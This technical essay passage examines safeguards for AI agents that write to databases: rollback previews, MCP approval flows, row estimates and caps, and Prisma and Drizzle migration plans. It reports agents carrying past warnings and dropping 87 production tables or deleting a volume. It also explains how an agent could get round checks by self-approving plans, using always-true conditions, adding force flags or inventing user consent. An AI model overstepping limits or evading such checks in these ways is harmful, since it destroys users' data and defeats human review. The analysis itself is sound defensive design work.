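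Some agent tools also run a query in a transaction and roll it back on MySQL. Glama's *test_execute* describes a tool that does this to check whether a query can run. If the query were DROP TABLE, the table would be deleted despite the rollback, unless the server filtered out schema statements first. An agent has little reason to suspect this, because the tool's description includes the phrase "rolls back afterward".

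PostgreSQL refuses to run some commands inside a transaction, so trying to preview them this way causes an error and changes nothing. These commands include VACUUM, CREATE DATABASE, DROP DATABASE and CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY, which builds an index (a lookup structure that speeds up searches) without blocking writes to the table. Careful developers use CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY on large live tables, so a migration written to avoid blocking writes may contain a step that a rollback can't preview.

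Pkg Stats' *PostgreSQL MCP Server* describes a function, `dry_run_sql_file`, that runs a file's statements inside a transaction, reports errors with line numbers and rolls everything back. The function skips commands that PostgreSQL refuses to run in a transaction, and statements that call `nextval` or `setval` explicitly. If a later statement needs an index that the function didn't create because it skipped the command, that statement will fail in the preview even though the real migration would work.

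The tool can also cause the opposite and more dangerous error, in which an agent concludes that PostgreSQL tested a statement it never ran. The tool doesn't count skipped statements as failures, and its documented example of a skipped INSERT returns `success: true` next to `skipped: true`, so an agent that checks only the success field would miss the skip. A comparison table on the same page lists the dry run as consuming no sequence values, but the sample output there includes a warning that an ordinary INSERT may consume them. The warning is right, because an INSERT can take a column's default value from a sequence without mentioning `nextval`.

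### From approval to commit

A person may take minutes or hours to review a preview. A tool can keep the transaction open in the meantime, or it can roll back immediately and run the statement again after approval.

Syahiid Nur Kamil's *PostgreSQL Full Access MCP Server* (2024) keeps the transaction open while the user reviews the result. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Kamil's server runs the agent's write, returns a transaction ID and ends the conversation to give the user time for the review. In a new conversation, the agent sends that ID to commit or roll back. The advantage is that the user approves a change PostgreSQL has already made, and no other session can alter the changed rows before the commit.

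The rows stay locked during the review, however, and VACUUM can't clear away rows that other sessions replace during that time. Kamil's server therefore rolls back after 15 seconds by default. That is barely enough time to read a result, answer in a new conversation and wait for the agent to commit, and a longer limit would make customers wait longer for the locked rows. The approval also depends on a setting in Claude Desktop, the application the agent runs in. Claude Desktop asks the user before each commit, and Kamil warns users never to choose "Always allow" for changes to the database.

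Rolling back at once releases the locks, but the second run may select different rows. About 140 of the shop's orders pass the 30-day mark every hour. If about 3% of them are unpaid, as among the older orders, the corrected UPDATE matches a new order roughly every quarter of an hour. The tool should therefore check, before it commits, that the statement has changed the same rows as in the preview:

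```text
preview(statement, parameters):
    BEGIN
    run the statement and collect the primary key of each changed row
    SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE
    ROLLBACK
    save a plan: target database, statement, parameters,
                 row count, hash of the sorted keys, expiry time
    show the plan and some sample rows to a person

execute(plan):
    stop unless a person approved this plan
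    stop if the plan has expired or has already run
    BEGIN on the plan's target database
    run the saved statement and collect the keys again
    if the row count or the hash differs from the plan:
        ROLLBACK and ask for a new preview
    otherwise:
        COMMIT
```

A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice it changes whenever the data does. The tool sorts the keys before hashing them because the database may return the same rows in a different order. A row count alone would not reveal a change if one order left the group and another entered it. The tool makes the comparison after running the statement because the changed rows are then locked. If it counted the rows with a SELECT and then ran the UPDATE, another session could change some of them in between.

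This check can still miss changes made between the preview and the commit. If the warehouse ships one of the orders in that time, the keys stay the same, so the UPDATE would cancel an order that is already on its way. Hashing the updated rows might not help, because their status is "cancelled" in both runs, so the tool would have to hash the old values as well. The check also ignores cascades, so if one of the 1,000 customers places an order after the preview, deleting the customers removes that order too. Adding each table's count of changed rows to the plan would expose this in most cases.

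A strict match can also fail too often. If one of 50,000 customers pays during the review, the hash changes and the whole plan fails, although the manager would want that customer's order left out. The agent can at least replace `now()` with a fixed date, so that orders don't enter the group as time passes. The tool could also save the approved keys and restrict the second run to them, while keeping the original conditions. Orders could then drop out of the group but not join it, so the reviewer would have approved every order that the commit cancels.

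The August 2026 version of sw-postgres-mcp, as documented by Socket, implements much of this scheme. Four tools let the agent preview deletions, inserts, updates and migrations, and only a fifth, `execute_plan`, can commit them. Each preview produces a token tied to a hash of the statement and its parameters. The agent must send the same statement to `execute_plan`, so it would get an error if it previewed the UPDATE with the payment condition and then left the condition out. For updates and deletions, the server also refuses to commit if the set of matching rows has changed. It can't apply that check to an INSERT, which has no existing rows to match. Every migration requires a person's approval, however few rows it affects.

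By default, the server also requires approval for any write of more than 100 rows and refuses any of more than 10,000, so it would reject both the faulty UPDATE and the correct one. The server has to run a statement to count the rows it changes, so refusing a write doesn't avoid the work of previewing it. Plans expire after 60 seconds by default, which is four times as long as Kamil's server allows but still little time for a careful review.

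Reviewers approve plans on a web page that only the machine running the server can open, and the agent has no approval tool. But the page requires no login and the agent already holds the token, so a coding agent that can run commands on the same machine could approve its own plan with a single web request. The agent at PocketOS deleted a production volume with a web request of that kind. For agents with this access, the approval page needs to run on another machine or require a password that the agent can't read.

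### Agent tools that offer or omit this preview

The server documented by Pkg Stats also has a tool, `mutation_dry_run`, for previewing single statements. It returns the exact number of changed rows, samples from before and after the change, and the name of any constraint that the statement broke. The agent doesn't have to use it, because the server allows writes by default and its `execute_sql` tool runs them directly. The tool description that the agent reads, reproduced in Glama's *mutation_dry_run*, advises using the tool to verify changes "before committing". The dry run can also connect to a different server for a single call, so an agent could test a change on staging and then run it on production. The server's responses include the name of the database they came from, so a reviewer can compare the two.

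On the Pkg Stats page, a review of the server by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, praises the dry runs. The developer added them after the test described in the review, in which the agent had to install a function in two databases. When a script failed with a syntax error, the agent sent the SQL through `execute_sql` instead. One favourable review by a model is weak evidence about the product, but the episode illustrates how easily an agent can turn to a general tool when a more restricted one fails.

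mcp-sql, a server announced on HN Showcase, has a preview mode that runs a data statement and immediately rolls it back. Its developer lets the model read freely but wants control over its changes. The server described in pkg.go.dev's *postgres mcp* replaces the reviewer with an automatic check. Its operator can add code that runs between a write and its commit, for example to roll back if the write changed too many rows. The rows can't change between the check and the commit because both belong to one transaction. But the operator has to choose the limit in advance, and a limit high enough for legitimate bulk updates will let through smaller mistakes.

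Agents can also write the BEGIN and ROLLBACK themselves if their SQL tool accepts several statements at once. Glama's *execute sql* documents such a tool in DBHub, a database server for agents. The agent should send the whole preview in one request, since a transaction belongs to a single database connection and the server may use a different connection for the next request. The rollback depends entirely on the agent, which can leave out the BEGIN or write COMMIT instead. According to Adela (2026), in *what is a database mcp server*, DBHub also accepts writes until an administrator makes a tool read-only. Transaction wrappers that accept several statements in one request have failed because the text can contain its own COMMIT, according to Bytebase's *What is a Database MCP Server?*. Servers such as sw-postgres-mcp and one listed by Glama now restrict each request to a single statement.

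A tool's name doesn't always show whether it runs the write. pkg.go.dev's *mcp-postgres* (2026) documents a server with a mandatory `dry_run` step before any change, but this step returns only PostgreSQL's plan for the statement and an estimated row count. It doesn't run triggers or check constraints, and it puts almost no load on the live system. For schema statements, the server also omits the plan, so a dry run of DROP TABLE gives the reviewer little beyond the statement itself.

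Some database companies protect writes without previewing their effects. Cockroach Labs' *CockroachDB MCP Server* describes a server that is read-only until someone enables its write tools, and that relies on the database account's permissions to limit what an agent can change. An administrator could, for example, let the agent update rows but not delete them, which would still allow the shop's faulty UPDATE. Actian's *write support* describes a server that asks the user to approve each write. The user sees the statement, the table and the database before approving, but sees the number of affected rows only after the statement has run. A reviewer would therefore learn that the faulty UPDATE affected 1,900,000 rows only after the database had changed the orders.

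## Estimating and capping the number of rows a statement will touch

Running a write and rolling it back gives an exact row count, but the database has to do all the work of the write first. PostgreSQL can also predict the count from its statistics, usually within milliseconds, however large the table is. The command for this is EXPLAIN, which prints the plan PostgreSQL would follow for a statement without carrying it out. For the shop's faulty UPDATE it prints something like this, leaving aside the cost figures:

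```sql
EXPLAIN UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE placed_at < now() - interval '30 days';

--  Update on orders  (rows=0)
--    ->  Seq Scan on orders  (rows=1898733)
--          Filter: (placed_at < (now() - '30 days'::interval))
```

The plan reads from the bottom up. PostgreSQL would scan the orders table, keep the rows that match the filter, and pass them to the Update step. The scan line shows the planner's estimate of about 1.9 million rows. The top line shows `rows=0` because that figure counts the rows a step returns, and an UPDATE without a RETURNING clause returns none. In the PostgreSQL developer thread *Output affected rows in EXPLAIN*, Damir Belyalov proposed adding the number of affected rows to the output. Tom Lane replied that the zero is intentional and that readers have to infer the number of rows written from the step below.

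An agent that takes the first row estimate it finds will therefore report that the faulty UPDATE changes nothing. PostgreSQL's documentation makes this mistake easier. According to *Using EXPLAIN*, the top figure should ideally approximate the number of rows updated or deleted, but the UPDATE example on the same page shows 0 at the top and 100 on the line below. Adding `RETURNING *` brings the estimate back to the top line, according to the bug report *EXPLAIN outputs 0 for rows and width in cost estimate*. A simpler option is for the tool to read the estimate from the step directly beneath Update or Delete.

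EXPLAIN ANALYZE is a different matter, because it executes the statement and prints the real row counts beside the estimates. If the agent has not opened a transaction, the change commits at once, and the output still looks like a plan. The manual suggests wrapping the command in BEGIN and ROLLBACK. A read-only transaction is a stricter guard, since PostgreSQL accepts a plain EXPLAIN of an UPDATE there but rejects EXPLAIN ANALYZE of one:

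```sql
BEGIN READ ONLY;
EXPLAIN UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE placed_at < now() - interval '30 days';
ROLLBACK;
```

### How PostgreSQL arrives at the estimate

The estimate is a product:

```text
estimated rows = rows in the table
                 × selectivity of condition 1
                 × selectivity of condition 2 × ...
```

The selectivity of a condition is the fraction of rows that meet it. According to PostgreSQL's *Statistics Used by the Planner*, the database estimates this from a random sample of the table, which the ANALYZE command collects. ANALYZE on its own changes no data. The statistics include each column's most common values and how often they occur.

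The estimate for the UPDATE the manager wanted is 2,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.95 = 57,000 rows, because 3% of orders are unpaid and 95% are older than 30 days. The true number is 50,000, so the estimate is close enough to tell this UPDATE apart from the faulty one.

Multiplication works here because an order's age is only weakly related to whether the customer has paid. It fails when two conditions overlap. Suppose the shop adds a `paid_at` column that stays empty until payment arrives, and an agent that wants to delete unpaid orders checks both columns to be careful:

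```sql
EXPLAIN DELETE FROM orders WHERE paid = false AND paid_at IS NULL;
```

Each condition holds for 3% of orders, and they are the same 60,000 orders. PostgreSQL still multiplies the two fractions and estimates 2,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 1,800 rows, which is too low by a factor of 33. A third condition that matches the same orders would lower the estimate to 54. Adding such conditions as a precaution makes the agent's preview less accurate, and a tool that blocked writes with an estimate above 10,000 rows would allow this 60,000-row write. Contradictory conditions cause an overestimate. No order is both paid and missing a payment time, but PostgreSQL would estimate 58,200 rows for that combination.

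PostgreSQL's *Multivariate Statistics Examples* shows how the planner can underestimate row counts, using a table of 10,000 rows with two identical columns. PostgreSQL correctly estimates that a condition on either column matches 100 rows. With the same condition on both columns, it estimates 1 row, although 100 still match.

The remedy is extended statistics, which cover several columns together:

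```sql
CREATE STATISTICS orders_payment (mcv) ON paid, paid_at FROM orders;
ANALYZE orders;
```

`mcv` stands for most common values. PostgreSQL now stores the most frequent combinations of values in the two columns, including "unpaid with no payment time" at 3%, and the estimate rises to about 60,000 rows. Another kind of statistics, `dependencies`, records how far one column determines another and takes fewer resources to maintain, but it would not help here because PostgreSQL applies it only to equality and IN conditions with constant values. The `mcv` kind does handle IS NULL, according to a design note in a copy of PostgreSQL's code that Apache hosts.

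Extended statistics help only with column combinations that someone chose in advance. A table has too many combinations for PostgreSQL to cover them all automatically, and an agent may well use one that no administrator anticipated. If a statement has conditions outside the stored combination, PostgreSQL still multiplies in their selectivities as if they were independent.

Estimates can also be out of date. Suppose an agent imports 5,000 orders with a misspelled status and prepares to delete them a minute later. The misspelled value isn't in the statistics yet, so the estimate may be a single row. By default, PostgreSQL automatically refreshes the statistics only after about a tenth of the table has changed, which is 200,000 orders for the shop.

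### Errors in statements that join tables

Errors in row estimates grow when a statement joins several tables, meaning that it matches rows between them. In 2015 Leis and colleagues proposed the Join Order Benchmark, a set of queries on real film data. According to *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization* (2019), each query joins 4 to 17 tables, and databases have more trouble choosing good plans for these queries than for standard benchmarks because the data is uneven and its columns are correlated.

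*Is it Bigger than a Breadbox* (2025) measured PostgreSQL's estimates on a lighter version of that benchmark. They were too low for more than 80% of the subqueries with two joins and more than 98% of those with four. At four joins, the average q-error, the factor by which an estimate is too high or too low, was over 68,000. A few extreme queries can dominate that average, so the share of underestimates better indicates what to expect from a typical statement.

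These were read queries, and most writes are simpler. But the database uses the same method to estimate how many rows a DELETE will remove when the statement selects them through several other tables, and its errors are usually underestimates.

### Counting the rows instead

A count with the same condition avoids these errors:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE paid = false AND paid_at IS NULL;
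-- 60000
```

The agent can run this count through a read-only account. Without a suitable index, PostgreSQL has to check every row in the table, even if few of them match. That takes a second or so for two million orders and may take many minutes for a table with billions of rows. The agent can run EXPLAIN first to decide whether the count is worth the wait.

Joins set a trap for counts too. Suppose the manager wants to remove every customer who has an unpaid order, and the agent counts before it deletes:

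```sql
-- counts pairs of a customer and an unpaid order: 60000
SELECT count(*)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE o.paid = false;

-- counts each customer once: about 52000
SELECT count(*) FROM customers
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE paid = false);
```

The first query counts customers with two or more unpaid orders more than once, while a DELETE removes each customer only once. The figure of 52,000 assumes that unpaid orders are spread at random. The agent can avoid the discrepancy by putting the condition in a subquery, as in the second query, and using the same condition in the DELETE.

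Neither number includes the cascade. Those 52,000 customers also have nearly ten paid orders each, and the shop's foreign key would delete these as well, about half a million in all. EXPLAIN misses them for the same reason. In CYBERTEC's *Insert / Update / Delete / Merge (ModifyTable)*, a guide to reading plans, the rows to change come from the step below the Delete, and triggers and foreign keys are side effects on top. To count the cascade, the agent has to look up which tables refer to customers and query each of them:

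```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE paid = false);
-- about 560000
```

The agent must then do the same for any table that refers to `orders`. A trial run in a transaction finds all of these rows even if the agent doesn't know about the foreign keys.

### MySQL's safe-updates mode

Estimates and counts help only if somebody reads them, but a cap rejects a statement automatically. MySQL's command-line program has had a simple cap for years, the `--safe-updates` option (alias `--i-am-a-dummy`). According to MySQL, it rejects an UPDATE or DELETE unless the WHERE clause restricts a key column or the statement has a LIMIT. The graphical MySQL Workbench turns this mode on by default, according to Bytebase's *ERROR 1175*.

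The rule is about how a statement finds its rows and ignores how many there are. If the shop ran on MySQL, the mode would reject the faulty UPDATE because `placed_at` has no index. It would reject the correct UPDATE for the same reason. An agent that wants to get past the error can add a condition that uses the primary key and is true for every order:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
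WHERE placed_at < NOW() - INTERVAL 30 DAY AND order_id > 0;
```

A LIMIT of two million would also get a statement past `sql_safe_updates`, since the server code quoted in MySQL's *Bug #91080 sql_safe_updates behaves inconsistently between delete and select* skips the key check whenever a statement has a LIMIT. The agent could even turn the mode off, because it is a session setting. Other programs that connect to the same server don't get the mode unless they set it themselves.

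The option also limits the results of a SELECT to 1,000 rows unless the query has its own LIMIT. An agent that previews an UPDATE by listing the matching orders and counting the lines will therefore get 1,000 even if the UPDATE would change 1,900,000 orders. A `count(*)` is unaffected because it returns a single row.

### Prisma 8's lints and budgets

Prisma 8, which also introduced redesigned migrations, has two optional checks on the queries an application sends. Both work inside its ORM (object-relational mapper), a library that lets programmers build queries from function calls. Madden presents the checks as guardrails against dangerous queries, whoever wrote them.

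Prisma's *Built-in* page on lints describes rules that examine a query's structure before it reaches the database. A DELETE or UPDATE without a WHERE clause causes an error by default. However, any real condition satisfies the rule, and the page recommends `id IS NOT NULL` to programmers who want to change every row. The shop's faulty UPDATE has a WHERE clause, so it would pass.

The rules also don't apply to SQL that a programmer or agent writes as text. Prisma checks such statements for a few patterns, but not for a missing WHERE. With the default settings, a handwritten `select * from "User"` causes an error and `delete from "User"` does not. This is a serious gap for agents, which often write SQL directly. Madden concedes a wider gap, that no tool can stop a process holding the database credentials from opening its own connection.

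The second check, budgets, sets a maximum number of rows per query (10,000 by default) and a maximum time (one second). The row limit covers only reads, so it doesn't protect against an oversized UPDATE. Before a SELECT runs, Prisma estimates the size of its result from table sizes that the programmer has entered in the settings, not from the real sizes in the database. Prisma's *Built-in* page on budgets says that "Writes are not estimated at all". A write that returns only a count of changed rows can exceed only the time limit, which Prisma checks after the statement has finished.

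If an UPDATE outside a transaction takes 1.5 seconds, the program receives an error even though PostgreSQL has already committed the change. An agent could easily assume the write failed and run it again. Repeating a cancellation does no further harm, but repeating a 5% price increase raises prices by 10.25% in total.

### Mistakes that stay under a cap

To limit writes, a cap would have to use the number of rows changed, as sw-postgres-mcp does. A cap of 100,000 rows would stop the shop's faulty UPDATE and allow the correct one, but it would also let an agent delete half the shop's customers. The agent could instead state how many rows it expects before it counts them, and the tool could stop if the two numbers differ widely. This works best if the expected number comes from a separate source, such as the manager or last month's report, rather than from the faulty condition.

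Caps on single statements also don't limit the total number of rows an agent changes across many statements. Developers often split large updates into batches to avoid holding locks for long, and an agent that meets a limit of 10,000 rows may do the same. It could cancel all 1,900,000 orders in 190 batches, each within the limit. To detect this, the tool would have to add up the rows changed over the whole task.

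A row cap won't catch a wrong condition that matches few rows. If a manager asks the agent to cancel customer 4117's ten orders and the agent types 4171, the statement has a WHERE clause, the estimate is about right, and the count may be exactly the expected ten. A reviewer can catch the mistake only by looking at the rows themselves, with the customer's email address beside each order.

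## Printed migration plans and force flags: Prisma and Drizzle

Row counts are little help when an agent changes a database's structure. If an agent drops the `placed_at` column from the shop's orders table, two million orders lose their dates, but PostgreSQL returns only `ALTER TABLE`. The usual preview for such a change is a migration plan, the list of schema statements a migration tool is about to run.

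Prisma and Drizzle, two toolkits for applications written in TypeScript, both work out their plans by comparison. A developer or an agent describes the wanted tables in a schema file. The tool then

1. reads the wanted structure from the schema file;
2. finds out the present structure;
3. works out which statements turn the present structure into the wanted one, in an order that the database will accept;
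4. prints the statements, saves them as a migration file, or runs them.

The commands differ mainly in step 2. `drizzle-kit generate` reads a snapshot that Drizzle saved with the previous migration, so it doesn't need a database connection. `drizzle-kit push` and Prisma's `db push` inspect the target database itself. Before version 8, Prisma's `migrate dev` replayed all the old migration files in a shadow database. A plan made from a snapshot can't reveal drift, such as a column that somebody added to production by hand.

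Two commands from the same toolkit can produce different plans. In *Drizzle Multi-Project Schema Issue*, a developer describes two packages that shared one PostgreSQL database, each set up to manage only its own tables. When run from one package, `drizzle-kit generate` wrote SQL for that package's tables with no DROP statements, but `drizzle-kit push` tried to drop objects that belonged to the other package, including `billing_period`, a list of permitted values. A reviewer who had approved the generated file would have had no warning of those drops. For the review to be reliable, either the plan has to come from the command that will make the change, or the change has to run from the file that the reviewer read.

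### A rename that becomes a deletion

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to rename `placed_at` to `ordered_at`, and the agent changes the name in the schema file. The tool finds a column in the database that the file lacks and a column in the file that the database lacks. Nothing in either description connects the two, so the plan may be a deletion followed by an addition:

```sql
-- what the tool may print
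ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN placed_at;
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN ordered_at timestamptz;

-- what the developer wanted
ALTER TABLE orders RENAME COLUMN placed_at TO ordered_at;
```

Both versions end with the same structure, so a check that compares the database with the schema file afterwards will pass either way, but only the second version keeps the dates. A reader who knows that the developer asked for a rename can spot the mistake in the printed SQL, because a rename doesn't need DROP COLUMN. However, the SQL doesn't show whether the column contains data.

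The damage would be less likely if the new column had to contain a value. PostgreSQL refuses to add such a column to a table that already has rows unless the statement supplies a default. If both statements run in one transaction, the error also undoes the drop. An agent could get past the error by adding `DEFAULT now()`. Every existing order would then have the time of the migration in the new column, and for the next 30 days the shop would find no unpaid orders old enough to cancel.

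Some tools add a data-loss warning to the plan, but the warning may depend on data in the development database instead of production. One Prisma user had added a search column to a table by hand, and Prisma's next generated migration dropped it. The user noticed because the development database held test data, which triggered a warning. With an empty development database, the user reported, Prisma generated the migration without a warning. An agent working in a database it has just created could therefore get no warning before dropping a column that holds data in production.

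Migration tools differ in how they handle a changed column name, which could mean a rename or a drop and an add. Alembic, a migration tool for Python, always treats it as a drop and an add, and its manual tells developers to correct the migration file. Django, a Python web framework, prompts the developer to confirm a rename, but assumes there was none if nobody is there to answer. Drizzle also prompts the developer, and waits for a reply.

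An agent may be unable to answer Drizzle's prompts. In *Cursor cant deal with drizzle db:generate?*, a user of Cursor's cloud agents asked whether the agent had produced a migration file with Drizzle. The agent said it had written the file by hand because it could not answer Drizzle's prompt asking whether `classes` was a new table or a new name for `user_classes`. The user tried Claude, with a similar result. Both agents ended up using Drizzle's `--custom` option, which creates an empty migration for the developer to fill in, and the user found that `drizzle-kit migrate` did not run the result.

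A Cursor representative confirmed that the cloud agents' terminals can't answer such questions and suggested a project rule telling agents never to use the interactive command and to write the SQL themselves. This avoids the prompt but skips step 3, the tool's own comparison of the two structures. The reviewer then reads SQL based on the agent's own understanding of the difference, so if the agent has misunderstood the request, the SQL will be wrong in the same way.

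### Preview modes in other migration tools

Most established tools can print SQL without applying it. They differ in whether they contact a database to do so.

| Tool | Preview command | Connection | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alembic | `alembic upgrade head --sql` | None | SQL for every migration from the first onwards, unless the user gives a starting version |
| Django | `manage.py sqlmigrate` | Needs one, to look up constraint names | SQL for one chosen migration, whether or not the database already has it |
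| Flyway (paid editions) | `flyway migrate -dryRunOutput=plan.sql` | Read-only | SQL for the migrations that the database still lacks |
| Liquibase | `liquibase update-sql` | Reads the database's record of past changes | SQL for the changes that the database still lacks |
| Atlas | `atlas schema apply --dry-run` | Inspects the target, and also uses an empty scratch database | SQL that would turn the present structure into the wanted one |

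None of these commands applies the migration to the target. Alembic only renders text, which makes it the safest to give to an agent. It is also the least informative about a particular database, because without a connection it can't look up which migrations have already run. Flyway and Liquibase can, so their output is more useful because it shows what will happen next on that database.

Atlas is the only tool in the table that compares structures when it makes its preview. The others print existing migrations, so they would miss drift. Some steps have no SQL to print. For example, a Django migration may run Python code that rewrites rows, for which `sqlmigrate` prints a comment that the operation cannot be written as SQL.

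Before version 8, Prisma previews schema changes with `migrate diff`, which can compare a live database with a schema file and print the SQL. `db push` has no option to print the SQL. It prints warnings about data loss and then either applies the changes or stops. Drizzle's `push` prints its SQL if the user adds `--verbose`.

### Warnings that name their own bypass

Push commands suit early development, when the schema changes several times an hour and the data is disposable. They apply schema changes immediately and leave no migration file to review. For this reason, *Database Migrations*, part of the documentation for the Makerkit web app starter kit, lists running Drizzle's push in production as a common mistake.

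Both push commands ask for confirmation before they destroy data, which gives a person time to investigate. In *drizzle-kit push tells me it found data-loss statements*, a developer who didn't understand why Drizzle would delete tables from the project asked other users before continuing. The code in the question chose between a production and a development connection string based on one environment variable, so the same command could reach either database.

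Agents usually run commands in a terminal that cannot accept answers to prompts. The migration tool detects this, prints an error and exits. Madden, the lead developer of Prisma 8, quotes two of these errors. One contains an instruction to add `--force` if nobody is there to answer, and the other lists `--accept-data-loss` as the way to proceed despite the warnings.

Printing the force flag is convenient for a person who knows what is in the database, but it also gives an agent that is trying to make a command succeed the exact text it needs to add. Madden argues that agents "often don't respect warnings" for this reason, though he gives no figures for how often they ignore them. His explanation fits the behavior of the agents at Replit and PocketOS, which both carried on past an obstacle.

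The `--accept-data-loss` flag also covers losses that the earlier warning didn't list. Suppose an agent runs `prisma db push` on a test database and is warned that the change will drop one unused column. It reruns the command with the flag. Prisma compares the schema with the database again, and the flag accepts every loss found in this second comparison. If the `.env` file has changed since the first run, or the agent reuses the command in another folder, those losses may be unrelated to the unused column.

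Drizzle's `--force` skips the data-loss confirmation but not the prompt asking whether tables or columns were renamed, so an automated run that both adds and removes columns can still stop at that prompt.

A stopped command can also mislead an agent. In *PostgreSQL Database Migrations*, a Replit user complained that the agent often ran `db:push`, wrongly assumed that the change had gone through, and then built on tables that didn't exist. The post doesn't identify the cause, but querying the database's structure after the push would have shown that the tables were missing.

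### One new field and 87 dropped tables

The most extreme case Madden cites involved Claude Code, and a user reported it as issue 36183 on the product's public issue tracker. By Madden's account, a request about one schema field ended with 87 tables dropped after the agent escalated past a schema warning. The `.env` file pointed at the production database, and "nothing in the tool knew or checked".

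This summary is a few lines long and comes from a company that offers a replacement for the kind of command it blames. It omits which command the agent ran and whether the user recovered the data. Madden describes the case right after the two error messages, which suggests that the agent followed one of them. If the tool was Prisma, either of two flags could have caused this result, and the two need different previews.

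With `--accept-data-loss`, Prisma drops anything in the database that is missing from the schema file. This would explain the loss if the production database held 87 tables that the agent's schema file didn't describe, perhaps because the file belonged to a different version of the application. In that case, a printed plan would have listed 87 DROP TABLE statements beside one ADD COLUMN, and a user who had asked for one field would have rejected it.

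With `--force-reset`, Prisma empties the database and rebuilds it from the schema file. An agent could have ended up using this flag even if the file matched production exactly apart from the new field. If that field was required and the table already had rows, Prisma couldn't have added the column without a default, and its error for changes it cannot execute has pointed to `--force-reset`. A plan that compared the two structures would have contained a single harmless line, such as `ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN channel text NOT NULL`, because nothing else differed. The reset came from the flag, so a reviewer who read only the SQL would have approved the loss of all 87 tables.

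An approval screen for migration commands therefore needs to show the full command with its flags, the SQL, and the database's address. Prisma prints the database's name and server when a command starts. That line would have been in the agent's terminal output, but Prisma didn't compare it with anything, and an agent that believes it is working in development has little reason to read a server name closely.

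### Prisma's consent check for agents

Older versions of Prisma suggested `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes the database, whenever the database's structure had drifted from the migration files. Prisma's first change was to stop suggesting resets, which according to Madden happened in version 6.5.

Prisma 6.15, released in August 2025, added a check that blocks `prisma migrate reset --force` when Prisma recognises that an agent such as Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini CLI has started it (Prisma, 2025). According to Prisma's documentation, the agent must then explain the action, warn that it irreversibly destroys all data, confirm whether the database is for development or production, and ask the user for explicit consent.

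This is better than an error that names a flag, because an agent that follows the error now has to ask a person. Asking whether the database is for development or production is also right, since that question would have uncovered the `.env` mistake in the 87-table case. But the user decides based on what the agent reports. If the agent has misread the `.env` file, it will tell the user that the database is for development, and the user will agree. It would be safer for Prisma to print the server's address directly to the user.

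The agent also relays the user's consent to Prisma, by putting the user's reply in an environment variable and running the command again. Prisma can't verify that a person wrote the reply, so the check depends on the agent's honesty, or at least on its reluctance to invent a quotation. This is a stronger safeguard than requiring a flag, but nothing technical prevents an agent from inventing the reply. Prisma doesn't apply the check to agents it doesn't recognise.

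For almost a year, the check also missed `db push --accept-data-loss`, the flag that Prisma's own error message recommended, although it covered `db push --force-reset`. In July 2026 Prisma extended the check to that flag and announced that an agent could "no longer opt into data loss without explicit user consent". This is true at most of the commands Prisma checks, since a project's agent can usually send `DROP TABLE` through any other database client.

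### Approving named losses in Prisma 8

Madden thinks the tool should not offer the dangerous action at all, and that stronger warnings are the wrong remedy. Prisma 8 has no reset command. Its schema file becomes a contract that records every table, field and index the application depends on, and Prisma's commands move a database towards that contract.

`db update` is the successor to `db push`. If a change would destroy data, it prompts for confirmation when a person is at the terminal. Otherwise, it blocks the change and returns an error with a machine-readable list of the destructive operations. In July, Madden described a `-y` flag that accepts only the operations in the current plan, such as dropping a particular column, and contrasted it with the older flags, which accepted any data loss.

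The contrast is weaker if an agent adds `-y` from the start, or if the command computes a new plan on the second run. The flag isn't tied to specific columns, so it would approve the losses on whichever database the command reached. Madden argues that the worst `db update` can do is move the database towards the contract, and that anyone who wanted to empty the database would first have to empty the contract "in plain view of review". This holds for a database that belongs to the application, but a production database with 87 tables that the contract lacks might be in as much danger as before.

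A later version of the command handles this better. According to Prisma's *db update*, the `--delete` flag takes the name of the thing whose data may be lost, such as a model (Prisma's term for a table as the application uses it), a field, or a table that no model uses. To drop 87 tables, an agent would have to name each one, unless the contract had removed a namespace (a named group of tables) containing all of them, in which case one name could be enough. Either way, a person reading the command would see what would be lost. Approval to delete one field's data on the test database would not permit any other data loss on production.

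Named flags also let an agent specify renames without an interactive prompt. Releasebot's *Prisma Release Notes* (2026) gives examples for a field in a value object, which is a group of fields stored together in one column. `--rename GeoPoint.lat:GeoPoint.latitude` keeps the data under a new name, `--delete GeoPoint.lng` discards it, and `--backfill` is for a field whose existing rows need a value. An agent in a terminal that can't take input can use these flags to state its intention, which a reviewer can compare with the request.

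Madden's post and the later documentation differ because Prisma 8 is still changing. It has been the default version since late August (Prisma, 2026), but Datta (2026), in *We closed 330 of your most-requested issues with Prisma ORM 8*, still called it a release candidate in October, with general availability expected later in the year. Releasebot lists the twenty-third candidate on 6 November. An agent that learned an earlier candidate's flags may use ones that no longer exist.

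### What the operation classes catch

Prisma 8 uses migrations for production. `migration plan` compares two versions of the contract offline and writes the operations to `ops.json`. Some developers worried that the new format hid their SQL. Madden replied in *Is Prisma 8 Ready for Long-Lived Production Apps?* (2026) that for PostgreSQL the file contains literal SQL statements, which `migration show` prints.

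Each operation has a class. Madden lists four: additive (adding a column), widening (loosening a rule, such as by allowing a column to be empty), data, and destructive (dropping a column). Prisma's *How migrations work* defines all of these except widening. The class appears in both the printed plan and its machine-readable form, so a team's automatic checks could reject any migration that contains a destructive operation until a person approves it.

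Such a rule would catch the shop's accidental drop of `placed_at`, but not the faulty cancellation of 1,900,000 orders if an agent put that UPDATE in a migration. Prisma defines the data class as changes to rows rather than structure, so it includes both an UPDATE that overwrites the status of every old order and a harmless one that fills in missing names. A careful rule would also send data operations to a person, with a row count obtained separately because the plan comes from an offline comparison and doesn't include one.

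The class can also be wrong. For statements that Prisma's built-in operations don't cover, a developer writes raw SQL and sets the class by hand. Prisma's *Editing a migration* gives an example that marks the installation of a database extension as additive. An agent could give a raw DROP TABLE the same class, by mistake or because the destructive class had failed the automatic checks. A rule that checks only the class would let the statement through, so a migration linter that checks the SQL itself is useful here.

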